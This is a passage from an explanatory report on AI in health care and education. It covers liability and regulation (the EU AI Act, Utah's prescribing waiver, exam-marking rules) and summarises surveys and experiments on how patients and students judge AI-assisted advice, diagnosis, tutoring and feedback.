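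Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from using AI. Their results also suggest that a doctor who fears a lawsuit is safest following the AI's recommendation. In the earlier worked example, a doctor who always followed the AI would raise the team's accuracy from 80.3% to 85%, the same as the AI alone, but she would still answer for decisions the AI was making.

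### When is the developer liable?

A developer can be liable for selling a defective product, for example if an update makes its software stop warning about a dangerous drug interaction. Software is harder to call defective if it makes mistakes only as often as its published error rate predicts.

A doctor's involvement can also shield the developer from liability. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on Britain and Ireland, observed that courts seemed reluctant to hold developers of medical AI liable. If the doctor makes the final decision, a court can treat that decision as the cause of the harm. A company therefore has a financial reason to keep a doctor involved even if the doctor's review does little for patients.

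New EU rules make it easier to bring claims against developers. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* describes a directive that extends liability for defective products to the makers of software, including AI. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, so for now most patients harmed by medical AI must rely on older national laws.

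### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 of the Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". "Support" could reasonably include enough time for oversight.

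Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a hospital might be able to comply by auditing the AI and stopping it when necessary. However, the EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means.

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness is enough. A tired doctor with a long queue can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong answer, as physicians trained to evaluate LLMs did in Qazi and colleagues' trial. The duty to promote awareness falls on the developer, but the hospital decides how long the queue is. A regulator would also struggle to prove automation bias if nobody knew the right decision. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias.

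Medical software is high-risk if it counts as a medical device and an outside body has to assess it before sale. Whether educational software is high-risk depends on how its output is used. According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page, high-risk uses include grading work that counts towards a final mark, placing students in courses and watching for cheating in exams. A learning assistant is also high-risk if teachers use its reports to decide grades, but a language app that students choose to use by themselves is not.

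These categories protect students from unfair decisions better than from poor teaching. An AI tutor could teach a whole unit badly without being classed as high-risk, as long as nobody used its output for grades or placement.

None of these requirements applies yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for education and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Legislators postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply whether or not their design changes.

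### Who may mark an exam?

National exam rules can be stricter than the AI Act. In 2024, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, said its rules don't allow AI to be the only marker of a student's work. Texas, by contrast, used a program that year to score most written answers in its state tests and sent about a quarter to people.

The English rule ensures that a person is involved in every mark, though it protects students better if that person marks independently, as on the GRE. Texas uses less human judgment on most answers but can concentrate its markers on the doubtful ones. Under either system, a student who appeals should get a fresh mark from someone who hasn't seen the original score.

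### American rules on therapy, insurance and software

Some American states require a professional to make certain decisions. Since August 2025, Illinois has banned AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions by itself, though licensed therapists can still use it for administrative work. California has barred health insurers since January 2025 from letting AI alone refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A physician or another qualified professional has to make that decision.

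California's rule applies to refusals, so an insurer can still automate approvals. This makes sense if the aim is to protect patients, since a wrong refusal may leave someone untreated. But a doctor can sign a refusal without reviewing it carefully. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used an algorithm to help refuse more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report.

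The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support software. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals, must not analyse medical images, and must let professionals check the basis of its advice so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In January 2026 guidance, the FDA said it would generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software would otherwise be exempt.

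The exemption rests on the assumption that professionals can catch the software's mistakes, which Green questions. Showing them its sources may not be enough. In the skin-disease experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who thought a citation supported the LLM's wrong answer usually gave up their own correct answer.

### Is Utah's waiver legal?

Utah can suspend its own laws for a company, but not federal law. Gerke, Cohen and Parikh argue in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the state's prescribing programme may break federal law in two ways.

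The exemption for decision-support software covers advice to professionals, so it wouldn't apply to a chatbot that deals directly with patients. The consumer group Public Citizen quotes the article's statement that Doctronic's chatbot "should probably be considered a device". If it is, Doctronic would normally need the FDA's permission before offering it, even in a pilot. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't tell AP whether they had sought the FDA's permission, and the FDA said it had not authorized any AI chatbots.

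The other problem is whether an AI may prescribe. Federal law requires a practitioner "licensed by law" to authorize a refill, and Gerke told Technology Networks that the plain meaning is a licensed human. Public Citizen considers it unclear whether an AI can be a practitioner. If it can't, the drugs could count as misbranded under federal law, which would make selling them a crime.

A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let AI count as a practitioner if the state authorized it and the FDA approved it. According to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), the bill's sponsor, David Schweikert, said it was "imperative we make this technology legal". That suggests he doubted it was legal already, though the bill's stated purpose is to clarify the law.

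The FDA had taken no action against the programme when Gerke and colleagues' article appeared. As long as physicians approve every Doctronic renewal, a licensed person still authorizes the drug, so the dispute over who may prescribe is mostly about the later phases. Nolla's acne app will raise the same issue once its AI starts sending prescriptions by itself.

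## What do patients think of AI in their care?

Most patients would rather have a doctor who uses AI than have AI replace their doctor. In experiments, though, people rate the same medical advice lower if they believe AI helped write it, even when they are told a doctor was involved too. Meanwhile, about a third of American adults use chatbots for health questions.

### Helping a doctor or replacing one

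In December 2022, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments, according to Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI*. "Relied on" could describe a doctor who considers the AI's advice or one who accepts it without question, so it is unclear which practice made respondents uncomfortable.

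*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries about who should make a diagnosis if AI and physicians were equally accurate.

| Preferred arrangement | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 6.6% |
| Both together, physicians decide | 72.9% |
| Both together, equal authority | 13.6% |
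| Both together, AI decides | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

The patients were not a random sample, and when they answered in 2023, 72% of them said they knew little or nothing about AI. Their answers also don't show what they would choose if the AI were more accurate than the physicians.

People in Britain are more supportive of AI in health care when staff check its decisions. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) asked 8,000 people about six uses of AI in the National Health Service (NHS). Half read that staff would check the AI's decisions, and half read that nobody was expected to. Support was much lower in the second group, especially for diagnosis and treatment.

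Results also depend on the answers people can choose from. The Health Foundation found that 54% supported using AI for patient care and 33% didn't. *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), a King's College London survey of 2,093 adults, found that only 37% supported the NHS using AI to help with clinical decisions, while 38% opposed it. But 23% chose "neither support nor oppose", and some of them might have expressed support if they'd had to take a side.

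It is hard to tell whether acceptance is growing. The share of Americans open to AI in their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026). In Britain, the share expecting AI to improve care rose from 33% to 38% between 2024 and 2025, but support for using it in patient care didn't change.

### Scans, prescriptions and therapy

People are most comfortable with AI in radiology. Clinical Services Journal's *Half of Brits unfamiliar with AI in NHS* reports that four in five people in a British poll supported using AI in radiology, but only two in five felt comfortable with AI in healthcare generally. Opinion is more divided on prescribing. The Health Foundation found that 50% would be happy for AI to choose their medicine or treatment if staff checked the decision, and 35% would not.

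People prefer a human most strongly for therapy. In the King's College London survey, 78% would trust a doctor more than AI to provide psychological therapy, and 5% would trust AI more. For predicting which patients are most at risk of a stroke, 58% trusted the doctor more, but this fell to 45% when the question described a doctor at the end of a long, busy shift.

Americans are also wary of chatbots as emotional support. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. 36% thought chatbots do more to hurt people with depression than to help them, and 17% thought they do more to help. The gap was smaller for stress, at 29% and 22%. The questions were about people using chatbots by themselves, so the answers don't show what Americans think of a therapist who uses AI.

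### The same advice with a different label

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) measured how people judged actual advice, whereas surveys ask people to predict their own reactions. Participants read four short online exchanges about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, acid reflux and agoraphobia (a fear of situations that are hard to escape). ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a physician had edited them, but the researchers told some participants that a physician had written them, others that an AI had, and the rest that a physician and an AI had worked together.

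In the first experiment, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated answers labeled as a physician's 0.28 SD more reliable and 0.27 SD more empathetic than answers labeled as an AI's. The gaps were almost the same, at 0.29 and 0.26 SD, when they compared the physician's answers with ones labeled as coming from both a physician and an AI. A second experiment with 1,230 British adults found the same pattern, and participants were also at least 0.31 SD less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved.

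These effects are small. A gap of 0.28 SD would lower an average rating until about 61% of ratings were higher. The label made no difference to how easy people found the advice to understand, or to how many saved a link to the service that had supposedly produced it.

Still, involving a doctor didn't help, which is surprising because most of the hospital patients wanted doctors and AI to work together. One possible reason is that those patients were choosing a physician who makes the decision. The label in the second experiment described a chatbot whose answers a doctor revised, which may sound more like automation with a safety check.

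The same researchers then tested how people judge the doctors themselves. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 American adults saw advertisements for family doctors and rated the doctors from 1 to 5. The advertisements either didn't mention AI or said the doctor used it for paperwork, diagnosis or treatment.

| | No mention of AI | Paperwork | Diagnosis | Treatment |
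|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every kind of AI use lowered every rating, by 0.16 to 0.41 standard deviations. The drop was largest for willingness to make an appointment with a doctor who used AI for diagnosis or treatment.

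*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up with 1,030 American adults that compared doctors who said they used AI with doctors who said they never did. People would pay less, travel a shorter distance and wait less time to see a doctor who used AI. They were also less willing to make an appointment with one, by roughly 0.56 SD, a larger gap than in the earlier experiment. But the promise never to use AI may have attracted some people, which would widen the gap even if nobody thought worse of doctors who use it.

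An advertisement also gives people little else to judge a doctor by. In the focus groups in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, patients generally said AI wouldn't change their opinion of their own doctor, and some said they would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with new technology.

People can judge health advice as much by its content as by its source. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults advice from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants found the human nurse's advice more credible, but whether the advice matched common sense affected its credibility at least as much. For chest discomfort, they were more inclined to believe advice to go to the emergency room than advice to treat acid reflux, although the reflux advice was right for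 the patient described. Compared with other participants, those sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent.

### What would patients give up for a human?

Researchers can find out how much people value a doctor's involvement by making them choose between options that each have some drawback. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Participants chose between pairs of visits that differed in the AI's accuracy, official approvals and training data, and in whether a clinician was present.

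Bracic and colleagues found that people were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. Compared with an AI worse than a general practitioner, an AI as good as one made people 19 points more likely to choose the visit, and an AI better than a specialist made them 32 points more likely. The researchers conclude that the AI's performance mattered most.

However, that conclusion depends on including an AI that few hospitals would knowingly use. Improving the AI from as good as a general practitioner to better than a specialist added only about 13 points, less than having a clinician present. A hospital with a reasonably good AI might therefore please patients more by adding a clinician than by improving the AI. Part of the clinician's value may have been having someone to talk to, since participants weren't told that the clinician would check the diagnosis.

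*Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 802 Australians aged 40 to 74. Participants would accept AI replacing one of the two people who read each mammogram if results came 10 days sooner. If AI cleared the lowest-risk mammograms without a human reading them, participants would want results 21 days sooner. The usual wait is only about two weeks, so faster results could not make up for that change.

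Participants were sharply divided, which these averages don't show. About 40% cared most about accuracy and had no strong preference about how the programme used AI, while 42% were strongly against AI and 18% had concerns about it. Many were also learning about screening as they answered, since only 21% had known that two radiologists read each mammogram.

People may care more about a human checking their test results than about getting advice from a human. In the Health Foundation survey, 70% thought having a human check an AI tool's outputs was more important than people getting test results as quickly as possible. But 45% chose quick health advice over advice that always comes from a person.

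There is less evidence on cost. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of choice experiments, found that people would pay an extra 8 to 26 US cents per month or visit for each 1% improvement in diagnostic accuracy. That is $2.60 at most for a 10% improvement, though people may pay more when they are ill.

### Why do so many people ask chatbots?

The share of American adults who use AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, according to KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation. Other surveys have found distrust of AI, but the people who distrust it are often not the ones using it. In KFF's March 2026 poll, 69% of those who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't.

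Some people who are concerned about AI still use it. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 21% of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI used chatbots for health. In the King's College London survey, 18- to 24-year-olds were the age group most opposed to clinical use of AI in the NHS, yet 88% of them had used a chatbot for some purpose.

People can use a chatbot and still want a doctor to make the diagnosis. Many turn to a chatbot when the alternative is a web search or doing nothing. PBS describes an assistant principal who works up to 70 hours a week and asks a chatbot whether an ailment is worth a doctor's appointment. In the British survey, 39% of those who had used chatbots for health advice said one of their main reasons was that they were unsure whether a problem was serious enough for a doctor, and 25% had been waiting too long for the NHS.

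In KFF's March poll, 65% of American AI users said speed was a major reason for using it, while 19% said they couldn't afford to see a provider. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, that second share was 32%.

Among chatbot users, 36% said a major reason they used them was that they felt more comfortable looking up health questions privately. But 77% of all adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Someone may be less embarrassed to describe a rash to a chatbot than to a doctor, and still worry about what the company will do with the description.

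Asking a chatbot first can lead people not to see a doctor. Among British users, 21% had decided against seeking professional care because of a chatbot's answer. Many of them may have been right, since minor problems often go away by themselves. In Bean's trial, though, people using chatbots were no better at choosing what to do than people using their usual methods.

### Should doctors tell patients?

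Patients want to know when AI is involved. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of American adults think it very or extremely important that their provider tells them. The share who want to be told is 81% when AI is used to analyse scans or make a diagnosis, and 56% even when it is used to schedule appointments. Yet 46% don't know whether a provider has ever used AI in their care.

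Many also want to be able to refuse AI. In the King's College London survey, 58% to 63% wanted advance notice and a chance to opt out, depending on how the AI would be used. The NHS doesn't have to offer an opt-out, according to King's Health Partners (2026).

The labelling experiments suggest that doctors will lose some trust if they tell patients they use AI. This is a poor reason to hide it, because the patients who would object are the ones who most need to know. The loss may also be smaller in practice. Of the 171 British respondents who said a health professional had used a chatbot in a consultation with them, 54% had felt comfortable with it, while only 24% of the other respondents thought they would feel comfortable. But those 171 people may already have been more comfortable with AI.

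How doctors explain their use of AI probably matters too. Reis and colleagues cite a study in which people put more trust in a human and an AI working together after being assured that humans would remain in charge of the decision. A hospital should give that assurance only if its doctors have the time and information to overrule the AI.

Patients don't always tell their doctors when they have used AI. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, some patients brought up what they had learned from a chatbot without naming the source, because they feared the doctor would belittle them. A doctor who doesn't know where an idea came from may find it harder to correct a chatbot's mistake.

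### What can patients' preferences justify?

A patient can refuse an operation that would help her, and she can have equally good personal reasons for refusing an AI's diagnosis. Her preference alone justifies telling her about the AI and, where possible, offering her a doctor instead. The public also has a claim to a say in how a health service it pays for uses AI. Britain's commission on regulating medical AI has therefore drawn on public opinion, including the polling and group discussions in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026).

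But preferences can't show that human involvement makes care safer. In the Health Foundation survey, 24% of the public agreed that AI is more accurate than a doctor at diagnosing illness and 36% disagreed, while among NHS staff 50% agreed and 26% disagreed. Only tests that compare doctors with AI can show who is right, and the answer will vary by task. For example, patients might have felt safer knowing that physicians reviewed g-AMIE's diagnoses, but the physicians' edits worsened more of those diagnoses than they improved.

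Patients' preferences can still affect their health by changing what they do. Pearce and colleagues estimate that using AI in ways people dislike could reduce participation in breast screening by up to 22%. If a programme found 29% more cancers per woman screened, as in Sweden's MASAI trial, but 22% fewer women attended, it would find about as many cancers as before (1.29 × 0.78 = 1.01). A fall that large may be unlikely, since few women have dropped out of trials of AI screening. A programme could also reduce the risk by letting women who object to AI have two radiologists read their mammograms, as long as it kept enough radiologists.

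## What do students, parents and teachers think of AI teaching?

Students use AI for schoolwork more each year, and more of them believe it harms their ability to think. Many still enjoy learning with it and find its feedback useful, but students don't always learn more from methods they enjoy more. Students may also be biased against feedback labelled as AI-generated, as patients are, but most of the experiments are too small to settle this.

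### More use and more worry

In RAND's December 2025 survey, 62% of American students said they used AI for homework, and 67% said that using AI more for schoolwork harms critical thinking. The 1,214 respondents ranged from middle school to college, according to MeriTalk's *AI use for homework jumps, schools urged to clarify rules* (2026). The share who said it harms critical thinking was 54% in February 2025, according to *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026). Prothero's *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (2026) reports that nearly seven in ten middle and high school students shared this worry.

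Some of them may have been thinking of their classmates. But a student can believe that AI is bad for her thinking and still use it because an essay is due tomorrow. When Stephenson and Armstrong asked British undergraduates what made them more likely to use AI, 47% chose improving the quality of their work and 45% chose saving time. Only 19% said they learn more with AI, while 20% said that learning more without it was a reason to avoid it.

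Teenagers seem to use AI in much the same way. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) announced a nationally representative American survey and noted that students know AI can threaten learning. Even so, Common Sense Media reports that 63% of those who use it for schoolwork do so to get answers instead of working them out. When asked what they do with an AI's answer, with more than one choice allowed, 35% said they correct or add to it from their own knowledge, 31% reword it in their own style and 25% leave it unchanged. Rewording takes some effort, but a student can do it without understanding the answer.

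Students disagree about how AI affects their contact with other people. Among the British undergraduates, 21% said it made them feel less lonely and 20% said it made them feel more lonely. Some had more time for friends because they finished work sooner, while others said AI encouraged people to study alone. In a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, half of high school students said using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher.

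Students also take personal problems to AI. Education Week (2025) gives figures of 43% for relationship advice and 42% for mental health support, and says these conversations often happen on school-provided software.

### Fear of false accusations

The British undergraduates' most common reason for avoiding AI was the risk of being accused of cheating, cited by 42%, down from 53% a year earlier. Students who don't use AI can also fear being accused. One described avoiding certain words in essays "because it might flag up as AI".

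Students don't agree on what counts as cheating. In the same survey, 61% had asked AI to explain concepts while preparing assessed work, but only 58% considered this acceptable, the highest share for any use. In the United States, only 19% of students told RAND in 2025 that their teachers had given them guidance on AI.

Some students have the opposite complaint, that classmates get away with cheating. One said that others were scoring higher "for not even doing their own work". Detection software can't easily satisfy both groups, because a more sensitive setting catches more cheats but also wrongly flags more honest students. Stephenson and Armstrong recommend clear rules for each assessment, with AI excluded from some and students expected to use it in others. If students take the AI-free assessments under supervision, nobody has to guess afterwards who wrote the answers.

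### Parents and teachers

In RAND surveys from 2025, 61% of parents agreed that greater use of AI may harm students' critical thinking, compared with 55% of high school students and 48% of middle school students, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (2026). Students became more worried later in 2025, so they may since have become as worried as parents.

Only 22% of school district leaders agreed. They may know more about how schools use AI, or they may see less homework than parents do. The gap matters because these leaders help decide which software schools buy.

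In a Pew Research Center survey in autumn 2023, most American public school teachers either thought AI tools did equal amounts of good and harm in schools or weren't sure. A quarter thought the tools did more harm than good, and 6% thought they did more good than harm. Many more teachers have used AI since then, so their views may have changed.

### Who should mark the work?

In *When Do Undergraduate Students Prefer AI?*, most undergraduates agreed that AI scores grammar and organisation accurately but doubted its ability to judge creative or subjective work. Students who found AI useful didn't necessarily want it to decide their marks.

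Students also tend to trust teachers' feedback more than AI's. *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* (Yu, 2026) cites a survey of 6,960 students at four Australian universities. Half had sought feedback from AI, but they considered teachers' feedback more useful and more trustworthy. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence, Peer, and Instructor Feedback Across Scientific Communication Assignments*, biology undergraduates who made infographics rated comments from AI and from classmates about equally on most measures, but trusted their classmates' comments more and used them more often.

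Yet some students prefer AI feedback, including those in the German and American trials, who learned about as much from it as from educators' comments. Speed may be part of the appeal. The German trial gave some students AI feedback immediately and made others wait as long as they would for a teacher's. Walker and colleagues report that students who got it immediately found it more useful and motivating, but didn't spend longer revising their essays or change more of them.

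### The same feedback with a different label

AI feedback usually differs from a teacher's in wording, length and speed. Researchers can test whether students care about the source itself by keeping the feedback the same and changing only whether it is labelled as coming from AI or a teacher, as in the experiments with patients.

Yu gave 52 international students at a Chinese university an essay in Chinese to revise, with comments written by an AI. Half believed that an experienced teacher had written the comments. These students rated the comments higher on all seven measures, including accuracy and usefulness, but the differences could be due to chance. An experiment of this size has about a one-in-six chance of detecting a bias as small as the 0.28 standard deviations found among patients.

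The students who thought the comments came from an AI made more revisions. Yu suggests they felt less judged and more independent. However, the essay wasn't their own, so they had little reason to feel judged by either source. More revisions also don't necessarily make a better essay.

A label might matter more in a conversation than in written comments. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), 27 American computing students took two half-hour tutoring sessions by text chat, one with a tutor labelled human and one with a tutor labelled AI. The same researcher played both. To explain the slow replies in the AI session, the team told students that the AI was giving them time to reflect. From the eleventh student on, the researcher did not know which label the student had seen.

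The students rated their relationship with the "human" tutor at a median of 19 out of 24, and with the "AI" tutor at 16. They enjoyed the "human" sessions slightly more, but felt equally competent after both. None of the differences was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing four measures. If there is a bias, it seems to affect how students feel about the tutor more than what they think of the teaching. One student said they couldn't have told the two apart without the labels.

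*Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) tested whether people work harder when they think their feedback comes from a human. In the study, 148 adults learned to make pictures with code, and one LLM wrote all the feedback. Some participants were told this, while others were told that a human teaching assistant wrote it. Those who believed the feedback came from the assistant spent 0.61 SD longer on the task than participants who waited just as long for feedback labelled as AI. This result narrowly missed the researchers' stricter threshold for significance.

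But 23 of the 50 people in the "human" group didn't believe the label. They spent less time on the task and wrote simpler code than people who knew they were dealing with an AI. Those who believed the label spent more time, by a similar amount, so the label may have made little difference on average. People weren't randomly assigned to believe it, so the believers might have worked harder anyway. Still, if a school passes off AI comments as a teacher's, students who see through it may make less effort than if the school had been honest.

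Earlier studies conflict too. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) describes studies in which students trusted AI feedback more than a teacher's, and another in which people liked AI feedback better when they thought a human had written it.

Students sometimes prefer human teaching for reasons other than prejudice against AI. Vu and colleagues cite a Java course in which students didn't know who had written their feedback, but found an instructor's more useful than GPT-4's and improved their work more with it. In the Turkish trial, students became less motivated when their teachers used AI, although nobody had told them about it.

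### Liking the chatbot, learning from the notes

The English note-taking trial mentioned earlier shows how far students' opinions can differ from their results. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues gave teenagers at seven schools two short texts, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis. The students had 10 to 15 minutes to study each text and didn't know there would be a test.

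Every student studied one text with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, which could explain words, answer questions and summarise. For the other text, 184 students took notes without the chatbot and 160 took notes while using it. The researchers varied the order and which text went with which method. Three days later, the students answered questions on both texts without help. The table gives average scores.

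| | First group: chatbot | First group: notes | Second group: chatbot | Second group: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering facts (out of 20) | 8.8 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Understanding (out of 12) | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Free recall (out of 50) | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The first group did better with notes, but only 27% preferred them, while 42% preferred the chatbot. The rest had no preference or weren't sure. Students found the chatbot easier, more enjoyable and more helpful.

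The students gave these opinions straight after studying. A clear explanation from the chatbot can make a difficult paragraph feel easy, and students may take that ease as a sign of learning. Putting the paragraph into their own words is harder, but it probably helps them remember the content three days later. Some students recognised this, and those who preferred notes often said that the notes were their own work or helped them remember.

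Students sometimes preferred the method that worked better for them. In the second group, about half preferred using the chatbot with notes, and 16% preferred the chatbot alone. The group did slightly better on facts and understanding when they used both the chatbot and notes.

The results may not apply to every school or chatbot. Two of the seven schools selected students by ability and two charged fees. About half the students often took notes for schoolwork, while only about 15% often used an LLM, so practice may have given note-taking an advantage. Newer chatbots explain better than GPT-3.5, but better explanations could make students even more confident without making them do more of the thinking.

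Other studies have found similar gaps between students' impressions and their learning. In *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), students with access to an LLM overestimated how much they had learned. Walker and colleagues describe a trial with 124 biology students in which those who used a text-only chatbot scored lowest, although they found the work easier and more engaging than those who searched a textbook did. They also report that students in Cao's trial who got hints before answers felt more encouraged and independent but learned less.

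Enjoyment and learning can also go together. In another trial, 58 American high school students learned about the brain from either an interactive AI tool or a digital textbook. Those who used the AI tool reported a better experience and scored higher, both immediately and several days later.

### What students want from a person

Students who doubt AI tutors often question whether anyone cares. In the study by Vu and colleagues, 11 of the 27 students questioned whether an AI could offer genuine connection or care. One preferred knowing that a person "has got my back". Some found the AI's praise artificial, though the same human tutor praised them in both sessions. In an older experiment the researchers cite, some students dismissed a computer's praise because they assumed it praised everyone.

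Students also want a tutor who knows them. Three students thought the "human" tutor's help was more personal, and none thought the "AI" tutor's was. A tutor can learn little about a student in half an hour of text chat, so the experiment probably understates what a teacher can offer after a year with the same class.

But a person's attention can also be uncomfortable. Knowing that a human was there made some students work harder, while others worried about making mistakes or asking too many questions. One British undergraduate liked being able to ask AI questions "without judgement". In the Cambridge trial, though, students with a human tutor were the least likely to feel stressed. A good tutor may be able to put a nervous student at ease, but a student who is too embarrassed to ask a person questions will get more help from a chatbot.

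It is unclear how much of this applies to children. The students in Vu and colleagues' study were 18 or 19, those in Yu's were about 22 on average, and the adults who learned to code were about 37. A nine-year-old may care more about whether an adult is sitting nearby than about who wrote the feedback, but none of these experiments tested that.

Finally, students need someone who can correct an unfair decision. If detection software flags a student's essay, she can show her teacher the drafts and explain how she wrote it, and the teacher can compare it with her earlier work. The surveys described here didn't ask directly whether students want a person to appeal to, but students' fear of false accusations and reluctance to let AI decide their marks suggest that they do.
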